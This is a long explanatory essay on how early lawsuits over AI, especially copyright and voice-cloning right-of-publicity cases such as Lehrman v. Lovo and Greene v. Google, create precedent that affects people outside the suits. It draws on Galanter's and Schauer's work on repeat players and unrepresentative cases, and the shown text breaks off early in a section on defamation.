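# How early AI lawsuits and test cases shape the rules for everyone

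## How one lawsuit makes a rule for people outside it

When courts in the United States, Britain and other common-law countries settle a dispute, the reasons they give make rules that later judges apply to other people. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski describes courts as building law "from the ground up, one dispute at a time", while legislatures build it from the top down. The first people to sue over a new technology therefore have an outsized influence on how old law applies to it.

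In the early 2020s, novelists, newspapers, photo agencies, music publishers and performers sued the companies that build AI systems. So did a few people without fame or money, including a job applicant and a bereaved mother. Some of these suits were test cases, brought or chosen mainly to get a ruling on an open legal question. In others the plaintiff wanted compensation, and any ruling was incidental. Either way, the ruling can outlast the dispute and affect people who never heard of it. How far it reaches depends on court procedure and on who had the money and motive to carry the case to judgment.

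### How a ruling travels

A judgment binds the parties to the suit, but the reasoning behind it can also affect people outside the suit by serving as precedent, an earlier decision that guides later courts. Courts must follow binding precedent and may follow persuasive precedent if it convinces them. Whether a decision is binding depends mostly on the rank of the court that made it.

US federal courts have three levels. Trial courts, called district courts, hear the evidence and decide first. Courts of appeals review those decisions, and most of these courts cover a region called a circuit. The Supreme Court hears a small number of cases from the lower courts, and its rulings on federal law bind every court in the country. A court of appeals' rulings bind the trial courts in its circuit and usually its own later panels of judges. In one case, Judge Ginsburg reversed a trial court that had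 relied on the wrong line of decisions and wrote that both the trial court and the court of appeals had to follow the law of the circuit.

A trial court's decision does not bind other judges. According to a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), it does not bind even the same judge in a different case. In *David Shelby v. M. Gelios* (2010), for example, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered whether a prison may hold prisoners jointly responsible for contraband found in a space they share. A trial judge in Colorado had sided with prisoners on that question, but the Seventh Circuit said that a Colorado trial judge does not make law for other circuits and that even other judges in Colorado were free to disagree. Not every trial judge sees it this way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *District Court Opinions Precedential Within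 the Same District?* (2010), a post on a law blog, quotes an Ohio court that believed its own earlier judgments bound it. Trial courts issued most of the early AI rulings. A well-argued ruling may persuade many judges, but other judges don't have to follow it.

The only binding part of an appeals court's opinion is the holding, the part the court needed in order to resolve the case. Suppose an appeals court rules that a landlord who rejects a tenant because of a scoring program's recommendation must show the tenant the score, and adds that employers probably owe job applicants the same. The rule about landlords is the holding, but the comment about employers is a passing remark, which lawyers call dictum. The court didn't need it to decide the case, so later courts may ignore it. They often quote such remarks anyway, especially when they have no stronger authority to cite.

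Many lawsuits end before any court reaches a holding. In a settlement, the defendant usually pays, the plaintiff drops the claim, and no judge decides who was right, so the legal question stays open for the next plaintiff. Outsiders still learn from settlements. In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter reported hearing that settlements in car-accident cases had "a kind of precedent value", since the lawyers in that field knew what earlier cases had settled for. Likewise, an AI company that sees a rival pay to settle a claim over its training data may start buying licenses, though no court has told it to. But the amount the rival paid may reflect its fear of a trial or its finances more than the law.

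### Playing for rules

Galanter mainly compared parties who go to court often, whom he called repeat players, with parties who go rarely, whom he called one-shotters. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies, handle many similar cases. One-shotters include the spouse in a divorce, the person hurt in a car crash and the criminal defendant. A pure repeat player has little at stake in any one case and has the means to pursue its long-run interests. A pure one-shotter has a claim that is either very large relative to his resources or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. Galanter meant these as the two ends of a scale, with many parties in between.

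A repeat player writes the standard contract, knows the specialist lawyers, and has staff who are on familiar terms with the court clerks. It also has an advantage in shaping precedent. Every lawsuit has a tangible outcome, usually money, and may also produce a rule. One-shotters care about the tangible outcome because they don't expect to be in court again. A repeat player may give up money in one case to get a favorable rule or avoid an unfavorable one, so it settles cases that look likely to produce a bad rule and takes those that look likely to produce a good one to judgment or appeal. Since one-shotters are usually willing to give up the chance of making favorable law in exchange for money, Galanter expected precedent to lean toward repeat players, which could happen even if every judge decided every case fairly.

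Stewart Macaulay's 1966 study covered car manufacturers and the dealers who sued them under a statute known as the Good Faith Act. The dealers wanted money, while the manufacturers wanted guidelines for their field staff, so it could make sense for a manufacturer to spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000. The manufacturers settled the suits in which the facts favored the dealer and fought the others, so the reported decisions favored the manufacturers.

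The incentive also works in the other direction, and the sums can be much larger. Suppose a company expects 1,000 near-identical claims of $50,000 each, and its lawyers put the risk of losing the first at 30%. If the company considered only that claim, its expected cost would be 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000, and it would offer the plaintiff roughly that to settle. But if the first ruling will decide all the others, the company will owe $50 million if it loses and nothing if it wins. Fighting the first case then has an expected cost of 0.3 × 1,000 × $50,000 = $15 million.

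How much the company should pay to settle depends on what happens next, because a settlement doesn't decide the legal question and the second plaintiff can still raise it.

| What follows the settlement | Expected cost of the remaining 999 claims | Most the company would pay the first plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| The next claim in court is just as strong (30% risk) | $14.985 million | $15,000 |
| The next claim in court is weaker (10% risk) | $4.995 million | $10.005 million |
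| Nobody else sues | $0 | $15 million |

The middle row shows Galanter's strategy. The company buys out the plaintiff with good facts and lets a case with bad facts set the rule. It could pay the first plaintiff $500,000, ten times what a complete victory would bring, and still expect to come out about $9.5 million ahead. The other 999 plaintiffs, whom nobody consulted, together lose about $10 million in expected compensation. In the top row, settling only postpones the problem, so the company has no reason to pay a premium.

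The example assumes that the claims are so alike that one ruling settles them all, that the ruling eventually comes from a court whose decisions bind other courts, and that every claimant comes forward if the company loses. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, the expected cost of fighting the first case would fall to $1.5 million. The example also leaves out legal fees and treats a 30% chance of losing $50 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $15 million, though a cautious company would pay more than that to avoid the risk. Finally, it assumes that the settlement stays confidential. If all 1,000 claimants held out for $500,000 each, the company would be paying $500 million to avoid a $50 million liability, which is one reason companies ask for confidentiality.

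A case settles only if the plaintiff accepts the money. Most plaintiffs probably would, judging by a survey Galanter cites, which asked Detroit-area residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Among people with discrimination problems, 31% wanted "justice" or vindication of their legal rights, compared with 4% of those with trouble over an expensive purchase and none of those with landlord-tenant problems. A worker who believes an employer discriminated may therefore be less willing to settle than a disappointed customer, and more likely to stay in court long enough to produce a rule.

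Galanter offered all this as conjecture. He cautioned that only a small fraction of lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rule should be, and that judges have preferences no litigant controls. In *A Classic at 25*, Richard Lempert (1999) objected that Galanter had never shown that repeat play itself makes the difference. Organizations that are often in court also tend to be rich and powerful, and statistical tests have had trouble separating the effects of repeat play from those of wealth and power. People who are often in court without money, such as habitual drunks, lose again and again. This is a serious problem for the theory as an explanation of who wins, but less so for the narrower point about rules, because a party needs both money and an interest in future cases to do what the car manufacturers did.

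One-shotters can acquire both by organizing. Charles Epp's *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* (1999) develops this more hopeful side of Galanter's essay and cites studies that support it, including one of legal services lawyers who won homeless families a right to housing in some US states. A writers' guild or a performers' union can do the same for its members. Many early AI suits don't fit Galanter's picture of a lone individual facing a company. A publisher with a large back catalog expects to deal with AI companies for years and can play for rules as deliberately as they can. The one-shotters affected by such a case are outside the courtroom, and neither side represents them.

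### One case standing in for many

Even when no party has steered the judge, a rule can come from an unrepresentative case. Frederick Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), challenged a standard defense of the common law, that judges make better rules when they have a real dispute before them. A rule covers many future cases, but the judge sees only one and has to guess what the others will look like. Schauer drew on psychology to argue that the guess will lean toward the case at hand. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so a person buying insurance a week after a hurricane overestimates the chance of another. A first example also pulls later estimates toward it, even when experimenters tell people to disregard it. The judge also wants to decide the dispute justly, and is tempted to announce whatever rule gives these two parties the right result.

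One of Schauer's examples is Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), in which the US Supreme Court had to decide when expert witnesses may testify. The expert blamed a manufacturing or design defect for the failure of a bald tire that had been poorly repaired several times. Schauer argues that the Court wrote a rule suited to bogus experts without serious data on how common they are. He makes a similar point about New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), in which Alabama officials were using libel law against the civil rights movement. The rule that came out of those facts protected the press more than any other country chose to over the next forty years.

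Schauer doubted that later cases reliably correct early mistakes, as people usually argue they do. Once a ruling has made an outcome fairly clear, people on the wrong side of it mostly give up or settle, so the disputes that might expose the mistake never reach a court that could fix it. Usually only repeat players, who go to court often over similar issues, have a reason to keep trying.

Schauer's evidence is a handful of examples, and he acknowledged that they prove only that the distortion can happen. He also conceded that legislators react to vivid events, and he did not claim that statutes are better than judge-made law. In a reply the same year, *Judges as Rulemakers*, Emily Sherwin found his points about the risks persuasive but thought his verdict on the common law perhaps too severe. Her view seems fair if the cases that reach judges are unusual only by chance. But Schauer's argument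 looks stronger than he made it when combined with Galanter's, because the cases with the facts that judges notice may have been deliberately chosen. A judge who took one of the car dealers' appeals for a typical dealer's complaint was generalizing from a sample that the manufacturers had picked.

### The first fourteen suits over generative AI

Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024) applies Schauer's question to fourteen suits over generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, that private parties had filed in American courts by October 1, 2023. She argues that judges in these suits are, in effect, already regulating AI, and that policymakers should consider what rules the courts are likely to make.

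Many of the plaintiffs were established authors and artists or large companies. Copyright law gave them a ready-made claim and enough money at stake to justify hiring a lawyer. People with other complaints had a harder time. In a suit against GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the judge dismissed the privacy claims in May 2023 because the plaintiffs had not identified the private information at issue. Solow-Niederman grants that AI suits may be no less representative than lawsuits in general, but does not consider that much of an excuse.

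The suits were also concentrated in a few courts. All but three were in the federal trial court for Northern California, where many technology companies have their headquarters, and some near-identical ones went to the same judge. The exceptions were the Authors Guild's suit in New York, the photo agency Getty Images' suit in Delaware and a libel suit in Georgia. Five more suits followed by mid-January 2024, four of them in a single New York district. In the common law, judges test a rule by disagreeing about it before an appeals court settles it, and two clusters of suits allow less disagreement than a dozen scattered courts would.

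Her example of odd facts is the Getty suit. The complaint set a Getty photograph of a football match beside an AI-generated image with a bent leg, players who blend into one another and a blurry Getty mark. The image is memorable but mostly irrelevant to copyright. The mark is relevant to a trademark claim that no other generative AI plaintiff had made at the time. A judge with that image in mind might write a rule for all image generators that fits only those that make visibly flawed copies.

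She also worries about companies that are not in the case. If a court finds no liability, they may take the decision as permission to collect similar data. If it finds liability, they may settle claims they could have won, or drop a product. She expected Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a dispute over a legal search engine, to affect chatbot makers this way. These effects don't require a binding precedent, so a trial court's ruling can change an industry's behavior while leaving the law unsettled. Early rulings can also have lasting effects. Congress wrote Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, in response to two early lawsuits, and judges still follow one appeals court's reading of it, in Zeran v. AOL.

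Solow-Niederman acknowledges that courts have advantages. Actual disputes supply concrete facts. In the privacy suit A.T. v. OpenAI, for example, the plaintiff described the political views and technical advice he had posted online, which gives a judge more to work with than general talk about data collection. Suits also draw public attention. The lawsuits by authors coincided with an open letter signed by thousands of writers, and one of the artists who had sued testified before a Senate subcommittee.

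Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose information, chiefly in discovery, when a court can order each side to hand over evidence. Walters v. OpenAI, a libel suit in Georgia, shows the limits of this benefit. The judge ordered OpenAI to identify the members of its corporate entities to prove that the case belonged in federal court. OpenAI gave up on federal court instead, and the information stayed private. A settlement at any later stage can also keep information private.

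She proposes more suits from a wider range of people, which would require cheaper access to lawyers, and narrow holdings from the first judges to face a new question. Schauer had also recommended narrow rulings and patience. But a narrow holding applies to fewer people outside the case, so it limits the benefits of a good rule as well as the harm of a bad one.

### Four questions for any early ruling

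People can rely on a holding only if they have the same kind of legal claim, in a court that has to follow the holding or chooses to. A strong ruling on copyright does not help someone who complains that an AI company collected their private messages.

A rule from one lawsuit applies widely when people unlike the original plaintiff can invoke it and can afford to. Galanter observed that many rules never take effect in daily life, because using them takes knowledge, attention and a lawyer. If a right is worth $300 and costs $10,000 to enforce, enforcing it makes sense only for people who hold thousands of such claims or can join a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many.

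Judging whether the deciding facts were typical requires looking at both the record of the case and the cases that never produced a ruling, including those that defendants paid to settle.

The loser pays first, but a large company can pass the expense on to its customers, and a small competitor may have to leave the market. People may also lose privacy, and those outside the lawsuit may lose a legal claim they once had. When a rule mainly serves the kind of party that fought for it and other people bear the burden, the outcome is capture.

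## Celebrities, unknown people and the right to one's own voice

An American who finds their face or voice in somebody else's advertisement usually has to rely on state law. Most states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Some states call it a privacy right, and some protect only people whose identity has commercial value. These differences come from two sets of lawsuits. Ordinary people brought the first in the early 1900s, over pictures in advertisements. Celebrities, and companies that had signed contracts with them, brought the second from the 1950s onward. Judges are now applying the rulings from both to AI programs that copy voices.

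### Two strangers in advertisements

Around 1900 the flour company Franklin Mills put a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on some 25,000 posters without asking her. Roberson said that people who recognized her from the posters, which hung in shops and saloons, had jeered, and that the distress had put her in bed under a doctor's care. She sued the flour company and the posters' printer. In Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co. (1902), New York's highest court ruled against her, four to three. The majority found no precedent for a legal right to privacy and feared a flood of lawsuits if it created one, but said the legislature was free to do so by law.

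The legislature did so the next year, too late to help Roberson. The statute, now Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, made it a crime to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. It also let the person sue for damages and for a court order to stop the use. Legislators added voices to Section 51 in 1995.

An insurance company printed a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, in a newspaper advertisement next to one of a sickly man in poor clothes. The advertisement credited Pavesich's good fortune to the insurance he had bought, but he had never bought a policy from the company. In Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co. (1905), the Georgia Supreme Court held that using a person's picture in an advertisement without consent violates a right to privacy, and that the person can sue without proving a financial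 loss. The Georgia judges were not bound by the New York decision and found its dissent more convincing. Courts in many other states later followed Georgia.

Neither rule required fame, and in some early cases fame hurt the plaintiff's case. Davey O'Brien, a college football star who campaigned against drinking by young people, sued a brewer that had put his picture on a calendar. In 1941 a federal appeals court ruled against him, partly because he had courted publicity and so had little privacy left to protect. In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), the law professor Jennifer Rothman argues that such losses were less typical than lawyers came to believe and that well-known people often won privacy suits over advertising. But the belief that such losses were typical gave celebrities and their business partners a reason to ask for a different right.

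### Something to sell

Haelan Laboratories, a chewing gum maker, had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell gum. Its rival Topps signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player who signed with Haelan had only promised not to sue Haelan for invading his privacy. Because the right to privacy is personal, Topps said, Haelan had no right it could enforce against anyone else.

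In Haelan v. Topps (1953), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that a person has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, separate from privacy, and can grant it exclusively to one company, which can then enforce it against competitors. He called this the right of publicity. The ruling did not require a person to be famous, but in practice an exclusive right has value only if a company would pay for it, and Frank's examples were actors and ballplayers. The plaintiff was a gum company, and no player was a party to the case.

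Frank wrongly predicted how New York's courts would interpret state law. In Stephano v. News Group Publications (1984), the state's highest court held that the Civil Rights Law was the only source of such claims in New York. By then, other states had adopted the idea.

The leading voice cases came from California. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency had a license to use a song Bette Midler had recorded and wanted her to sing it in a car commercial. When Midler's agent refused, the agency hired Ula Hedwig, one of her former backup singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In Midler v. Ford (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a seller breaks California law by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. That rule requires fame, while California's Civil Code Section 3344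 protects anyone's voice. Midler could not use the statute because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992) settled how well known a voice must be for the law to protect it from imitation in advertising. Tom Waits, a gravel-voiced singer who refused on principle to do commercials, sued over a snack advertisement sung by an impersonator, and a jury awarded him more than $2 million. Frito-Lay objected to the judge's instruction that a voice is widely known if a large number of people across a relatively large area know it. The appeals court approved the instruction, so a singer doesn't need to be a superstar, but one known only in a single town would still fail the test.

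These rulings did some harm to two little-known singers, Hedwig and Waits's impersonator, Stephen Carter. Both had earned money with their own voices, and after 1988 California advertisers had good reason not to hire singers like them. The harm is limited because the rulings cover only deliberate imitation, so a singer who happens to sound like Midler can still work.

### Two voice actors and a cloning company

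Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are little-known voice actors in New York who usually charge hundreds or thousands of dollars a project. In 2019 and 2020 they each took a job from an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, a website for freelance work. Lehrman's buyer paid him $1,200 for recordings for "research purposes only" and, at his request, guaranteed that they would be used for nothing else. Sage's buyer paid her $400 to read what the buyer described as test scripts for radio advertisements, and told her that nobody outside the company would hear them.

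The buyers were an employee and, according to the complaint, a co-founder of Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated voice-overs by subscription. In the summer of 2023, the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice under the name Kyle Snow and a clone of hers as Sally Coleman. When their lawyer wrote to complain, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices weren't popular, and that it had removed them. The actors say the voices stayed on sale. They sued in May 2024, for themselves and for a proposed class of other voice actors.

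In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss, so he assumed the actors' account was true. He noted that some of the questions were new and that the answers could affect "ordinary citizens who may fear the loss of dominion over their own identities".

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages limited what the buyer could do, and a screen name can count as a signature |
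| New York Civil Rights Law, Sections 50 and 51 | Continues | A recognizable clone uses the person's voice |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo allegedly misled subscribers about the rights they were buying |
| Copyright in Sage's recording, which Lovo played in a pitch to investors | Continues | Lovo used the actual recording, and the basic Fiverr license did not cover promotion |
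| Copyright, for training the AI | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't extend to new recordings that imitate it |
| Trademark, for suggesting a connection with the actors | Dismissed | The voices were the product, and did not serve as a sign of who had made it |
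| Federal false advertising | Dismissed | A false claim to hold the rights to a voice does not misdescribe the product itself |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and alleged no loss that New York law compensates |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Dismissed | The Civil Rights Law replaces such claims in New York |

#### Why the trademark claims failed

The actors relied on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids a business to suggest falsely that someone is connected with its product or approves of it. Lovo argued that the statute does not protect voices and that, in any case, the actors were not celebrities. Oetken rejected both arguments. He reasoned that a voice can identify a person as well as a face can, and that the test is whether consumers are likely to be confused, which could happen even if the person's reputation falls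 well short of celebrity.

The judge dismissed the claims because trademark law protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from, and Lehrman's and Sage's clients were buying the voices themselves. He compared the voices to the photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar that Ruth's daughters had sued over. People recognized Ruth, but the daughters lost because the pictures were part of the calendar's content and did not identify its publisher. The judge said explicitly that lack of fame was not the reason the actors lost.

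Fame would still have made a trademark claim easier. Oetken accepted that celebrities can sue under the same provision when a company uses their likeness to imply an endorsement, but he declined to extend those cases to people who sell their voices as a service. The actors could also have tried to show that the public had come to treat their voices as brands. Courts judge that by advertising budgets, sales and unsolicited media coverage, which most voice actors, unlike stars, don't have.

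A win for the two actors on their Lanham Act claim could have hurt other unknown people. Oetken imagined a new voice actor who happened to sound like Lehrman. Because the Act doesn't require intent, on the actors' theory Lehrman could have sued the newcomer for having a similar voice. The ruling protects that person, but it leaves voice actors outside New York with one fewer claim against companies that clone their voices.

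#### Why the New York statute worked

Section 51 lets "any person" sue a business that uses their voice for advertising or trade in New York without written consent. Lovo argued that the statute did not cover digital clones of living people. In 2021 the legislature had passed a separate section on digital replicas of dead performers, and Lovo took this to mean that the older sections did not cover replicas at all. Oetken answered that the legislature had not needed to mention living people, because New York's highest court had already said in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "portrait".

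In the 2018 case, the actress Lindsay Lohan had sued a video game company over a character she thought was modeled on her. She lost because the judges did not find the character recognizable as her. Their comment about computer-generated images was arguably dictum, meaning it was not needed to decide the case. Seven years later, the comment still helped two people with far less money than Lohan.

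Lovo also pointed out that it had sold the voices under invented names. Oetken replied that accepting this defense would create a large loophole in the statute. Colleagues had sworn that the clones sounded like Lehrman and Sage, and Lovo itself had advertised its clones as nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

The time limit nearly defeated the claim. Under Section 51, people have one year to sue from when the material first appears, even if they don't know about it. Lovo had released much of the material well before May 2023, a year before the suit. Oetken let the claim continue because each new clip the software makes may count as a fresh publication. A claim over a single old advertisement would probably have been too late. The deadline is a serious weakness for unknown people, who have no agents or fans looking out for them. Lehrman and Sage found out by chance, from a podcast.

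Lovo had promised its paying subscribers full commercial rights, but a subscriber who uses a clone without the actor's written consent could also be liable under the same statute. Even a small business that bought a cheap cloned voice in good faith could be sued. The consumer protection claim survived because of this risk to customers.

For now, the ruling is one federal trial judge's interpretation of a New York statute, based on facts nobody has yet proved, and the state's courts can interpret the statute differently. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), a chart from the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, still listed the case in May 2026 and did not mark it as settled.

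### Better-known voices

The best-known dispute over an AI voice that sounded like a celebrity's came before the Lovo ruling. In 2024 the film star Scarlett Johansson complained that one of the voices of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI stopped using the voice but said it belonged to another actress, whom the company had hired. The dispute never became a lawsuit, so no court decided whether Johansson had a claim, and it set no rule for anyone else. A voice actor with the same complaint but no publicity would have had to sue.

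#### David Greene and NotebookLM

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google in a California court in January (*Greene v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google's NotebookLM can turn a user's documents into a podcast with AI hosts, and Greene says the male host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. He is suing under Section 3344 and the common-law right behind Midler's win, along with two related claims. Google denies the allegation and says the voice comes from a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The same summary says a forensic analysis cited in the lawsuit found, with 53 to 60% confidence, that Greene's recordings had been used to train the voice, which is weak support for a central allegation.

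Google first moved the case to federal court. It argued that Greene's state claims were really about the copying of his broadcasts, and that federal copyright law therefore displaced them. In *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. Greene's claims concerned the voice the product generated, regardless of what had gone into it, and copyright doesn't cover a voice. Breyer found the claims just like Midler's, except that AI had produced the voice instead of a singer.

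This part of the case could help people who are not famous. If Google's argument had succeeded, a company could have answered many state-law voice claims by saying it had trained its AI on recordings. Anyone can now cite Breyer's reasoning against that defense, but it doesn't bind other judges, and he was applying a rule that resolves doubts in favor of returning a case to state court. Federal law also bars appeals from most orders of this kind, so a higher court is unlikely to review this one.

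In October the state court overruled Google's demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, as Cameron Coats reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026). The judge decided only that Google must answer Greene's claims, and Greene has not won the case.

The comparison with Midler could hurt less famous people. Midler's court treated a soundalike as an imitation, which put it outside Section 3344 and left her with a right that only people with widely known voices have. If California courts treat an AI clone the same way, Greene can still sue, because by his own account his programs have reached millions of listeners, but Lehrman and Sage could not. If the courts decide instead that a clone made from someone's recordings uses the actual voice, Section 3344 would cover everyone. It sets a minimum award of $750, well below the cost of a lawsuit,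 and makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which helps people with strong cases and deters people with doubtful ones.

If Google's account is true, an unknown actor recorded the voice, as OpenAI said of the voice Johansson objected to. A ruling that protected Greene against any similar voice could stop that actor, who is not a party to the dispute, from selling their own voice. Midler's rule avoids this if courts require proof that the company set out to imitate the famous person.

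#### Kenjiro Tsuda in Tokyo

On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled in a suit over an AI copy of the deep voice of Kenjiro Tsuda, a star of Japanese animated series. An anonymous TikTok account with more than 200,000 subscribers had used the voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. Tsuda wanted the videos deleted, but the court dismissed the request because the account had already closed. These facts come from Mari Yamaguchi's Associated Press report, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*.

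The court nevertheless stated a general rule, and it was the first in Japan to recognize a right to one's voice. The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, compared a voice to a portrait as a symbol of individual personality. Under the rule, using a voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, can infringe publicity rights. Yamaguchi quotes the judge as applying this to Tsuda's voice. But *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), a newsletter that drew on trade press reports, states that the court did not decide whether anyone had infringed his rights. That account fits the dismissal better. An American lawyer would call the rule dictum, since the court did not need it to dismiss Tsuda's case.

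The rule may still have influence. Japan has no statute on voice rights, and its Supreme Court did not recognize publicity rights in names and portraits until 2012. The Tokyo Ticker also reported that the economy ministry was considering whether to mention voices explicitly in the unfair competition law. The rule's scope is less certain. News On Japan's *Tokyo Court Recognizes Voice Rights in Landmark AI Ruling* described it as covering voices that resemble celebrities' voices, and a test based on commercial appeal would seem to exclude people whose voices have never earned money.

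#### Jason Isbell and Suno

Jason Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, and several other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. They say users can type an artist's name and get music and cover art that evoke the artist. The suit relies on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, according to The Tokyo Ticker. Suno answers that the user writes the request, that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre, and that nobody owns a style.

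No judge has ruled on those arguments. On 24 November the musicians filed an amended complaint that added sixteen acts, including The Chicks and the estates of two artists. The next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss because the amended complaint had replaced the one Suno was challenging. Suno can file another motion.

A win for the musicians would mainly help those whose names users type into the system. An unknown singer whose recordings had gone into the same system would gain little, because users would rarely request her by name. The ruling could also hurt her if the court defined a person's identity so broadly that it covered musical style, since human musicians also learn by imitating others.

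Less famous people have sued as well. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that the two companies were asking federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others, who say the companies used their voices to develop AI and other voice technology. Those suits may help people like Lehrman and Sage more than any of the celebrity disputes.

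### Who can sue under the newer laws

Legislators have moved toward protecting everyone. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, gives every individual a right that covers both their real voice and simulations of it. The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide against realistic digital copies of a person. The table compares the Tennessee law with the federal bill as introduced in April 2025.

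| | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill, April 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Any individual, famous or not | Any individual, famous or not |
| What it covers | Name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulated voice that people can readily identify | Highly realistic computer-generated copies of a voice or visual likeness |
| Who else can sue | Heirs and buyers of the right, and a record company with an exclusive contract with the artist | Heirs and licensees who hold the right, and a record company with an exclusive contract with the artist |
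| Selling the right during life | Allowed | Not allowed, but a person can license it for up to ten years at a time |
| After death | Ten years, and longer if the heirs keep using it commercially | Ten years, renewable up to seventy if the owner keeps using it |

Unlike Midler's rule, neither law requires the person to be famous, and in this both follow the New York statute of 1903. The bill would also set minimum damages, starting at $5,000 per work, which would help people who can't prove that they lost a fee. That minimum is more than four times what Lovo paid Lehrman, but it would still cover very little of the cost of a contested federal lawsuit. Most people would probably benefit more from the bill's procedure for getting online services to take down copies on request.

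The two laws treat people differently mainly by giving record companies the power to sue. A label can pay its own lawyers to enforce the right of a singer under contract, while a voice actor who takes small jobs has no such backer. Labels are often in court and, like Marc Galanter's repeat players, will influence which disputes produce the first rulings on these laws.

### When someone else owns the voice

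In *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012), Jennifer Rothman objects to letting people sell the right at all, because someone else could then own the right to their face or voice. A young actor might sign it over to a studio, or a musician to a label, in a first contract. The company could then license the person's identity for uses the person dislikes, or stop the person from using it. Rothman also warned about involuntary transfers to creditors or a former spouse. In 2006 the father of Ron Goldman, whom a civil jury had found O.J. Simpson responsible for killing, asked a California judge for Simpson's publicity rights to help pay the judgment. The judge refused, but the request was logical if the right is treated as ordinary property.

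Oetken had similar concerns, and cited Rothman's work, when he dismissed the trademark claims in the Lovo case. He described a suit in which a society that owned the rights of Jacques Cousteau, the undersea explorer, stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. In another, a trial judge ordered a social media influencer to give control of her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name. An appeals court later set aside part of that order.

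Defenders of transferable rights reply, much as Judge Frank did in the gum case, that a company will pay more for an exclusive right it can enforce itself, so a performer who can't sell one will earn less. Melville Nimmer, a lawyer at Paramount Pictures, made the argument at length in an influential 1954 article on the right of publicity. Companies can also afford to sue when an individual can't. Stars do profit from selling permission. The actors Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have made deals that let the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs copy their voices.

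The reply is persuasive for people who can bargain, but it justifies licenses better than outright sales, because an exclusive license can give a company most of what it needs and still end. The NO FAKES bill takes roughly that position by limiting licenses to ten years and requiring them to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. The difference between a license and a sale could be small for a new artist who has to sign whatever the label offers, and may have to sign again when the ten years are up.

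Lehrman and Sage bargained more carefully than most people would, asking what the recordings were for and getting the limits in writing. But Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers all intellectual property rights in delivered work by default, and the actors' claims survived partly because a later paragraph of those terms made an exception for voice-overs. If people could sell the right to their own voice through terms like these, a freelancer could lose that right by accepting them for a $400 job.

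## A newspaper, a radio host and false statements by chatbots

Under defamation law, someone who tells others a falsehood that damages a person's reputation can owe that person money. Written defamation is called libel. The most important American rule on libel came from a suit against a newspaper that could afford to take the case to the Supreme Court, and people with much less money have used the rule since. Judges now have to work out how it applies when a chatbot invents an accusation.

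### The Times and four ministers

In March 1960 a committee supporting Martin Luther King Jr. paid $4,800 for a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *The New York Times v. Sullivan*. The advertisement described a campaign of terror against civil rights protesters in the South and got several details wrong, including how many times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the Montgomery city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel, though the advertisement did not name him. He did not try to prove financial loss, and none of his witnesses said they had believed the accusations about him. Alabama law let the jury presume that he had suffered harm, and the jury awarded him $500,000.

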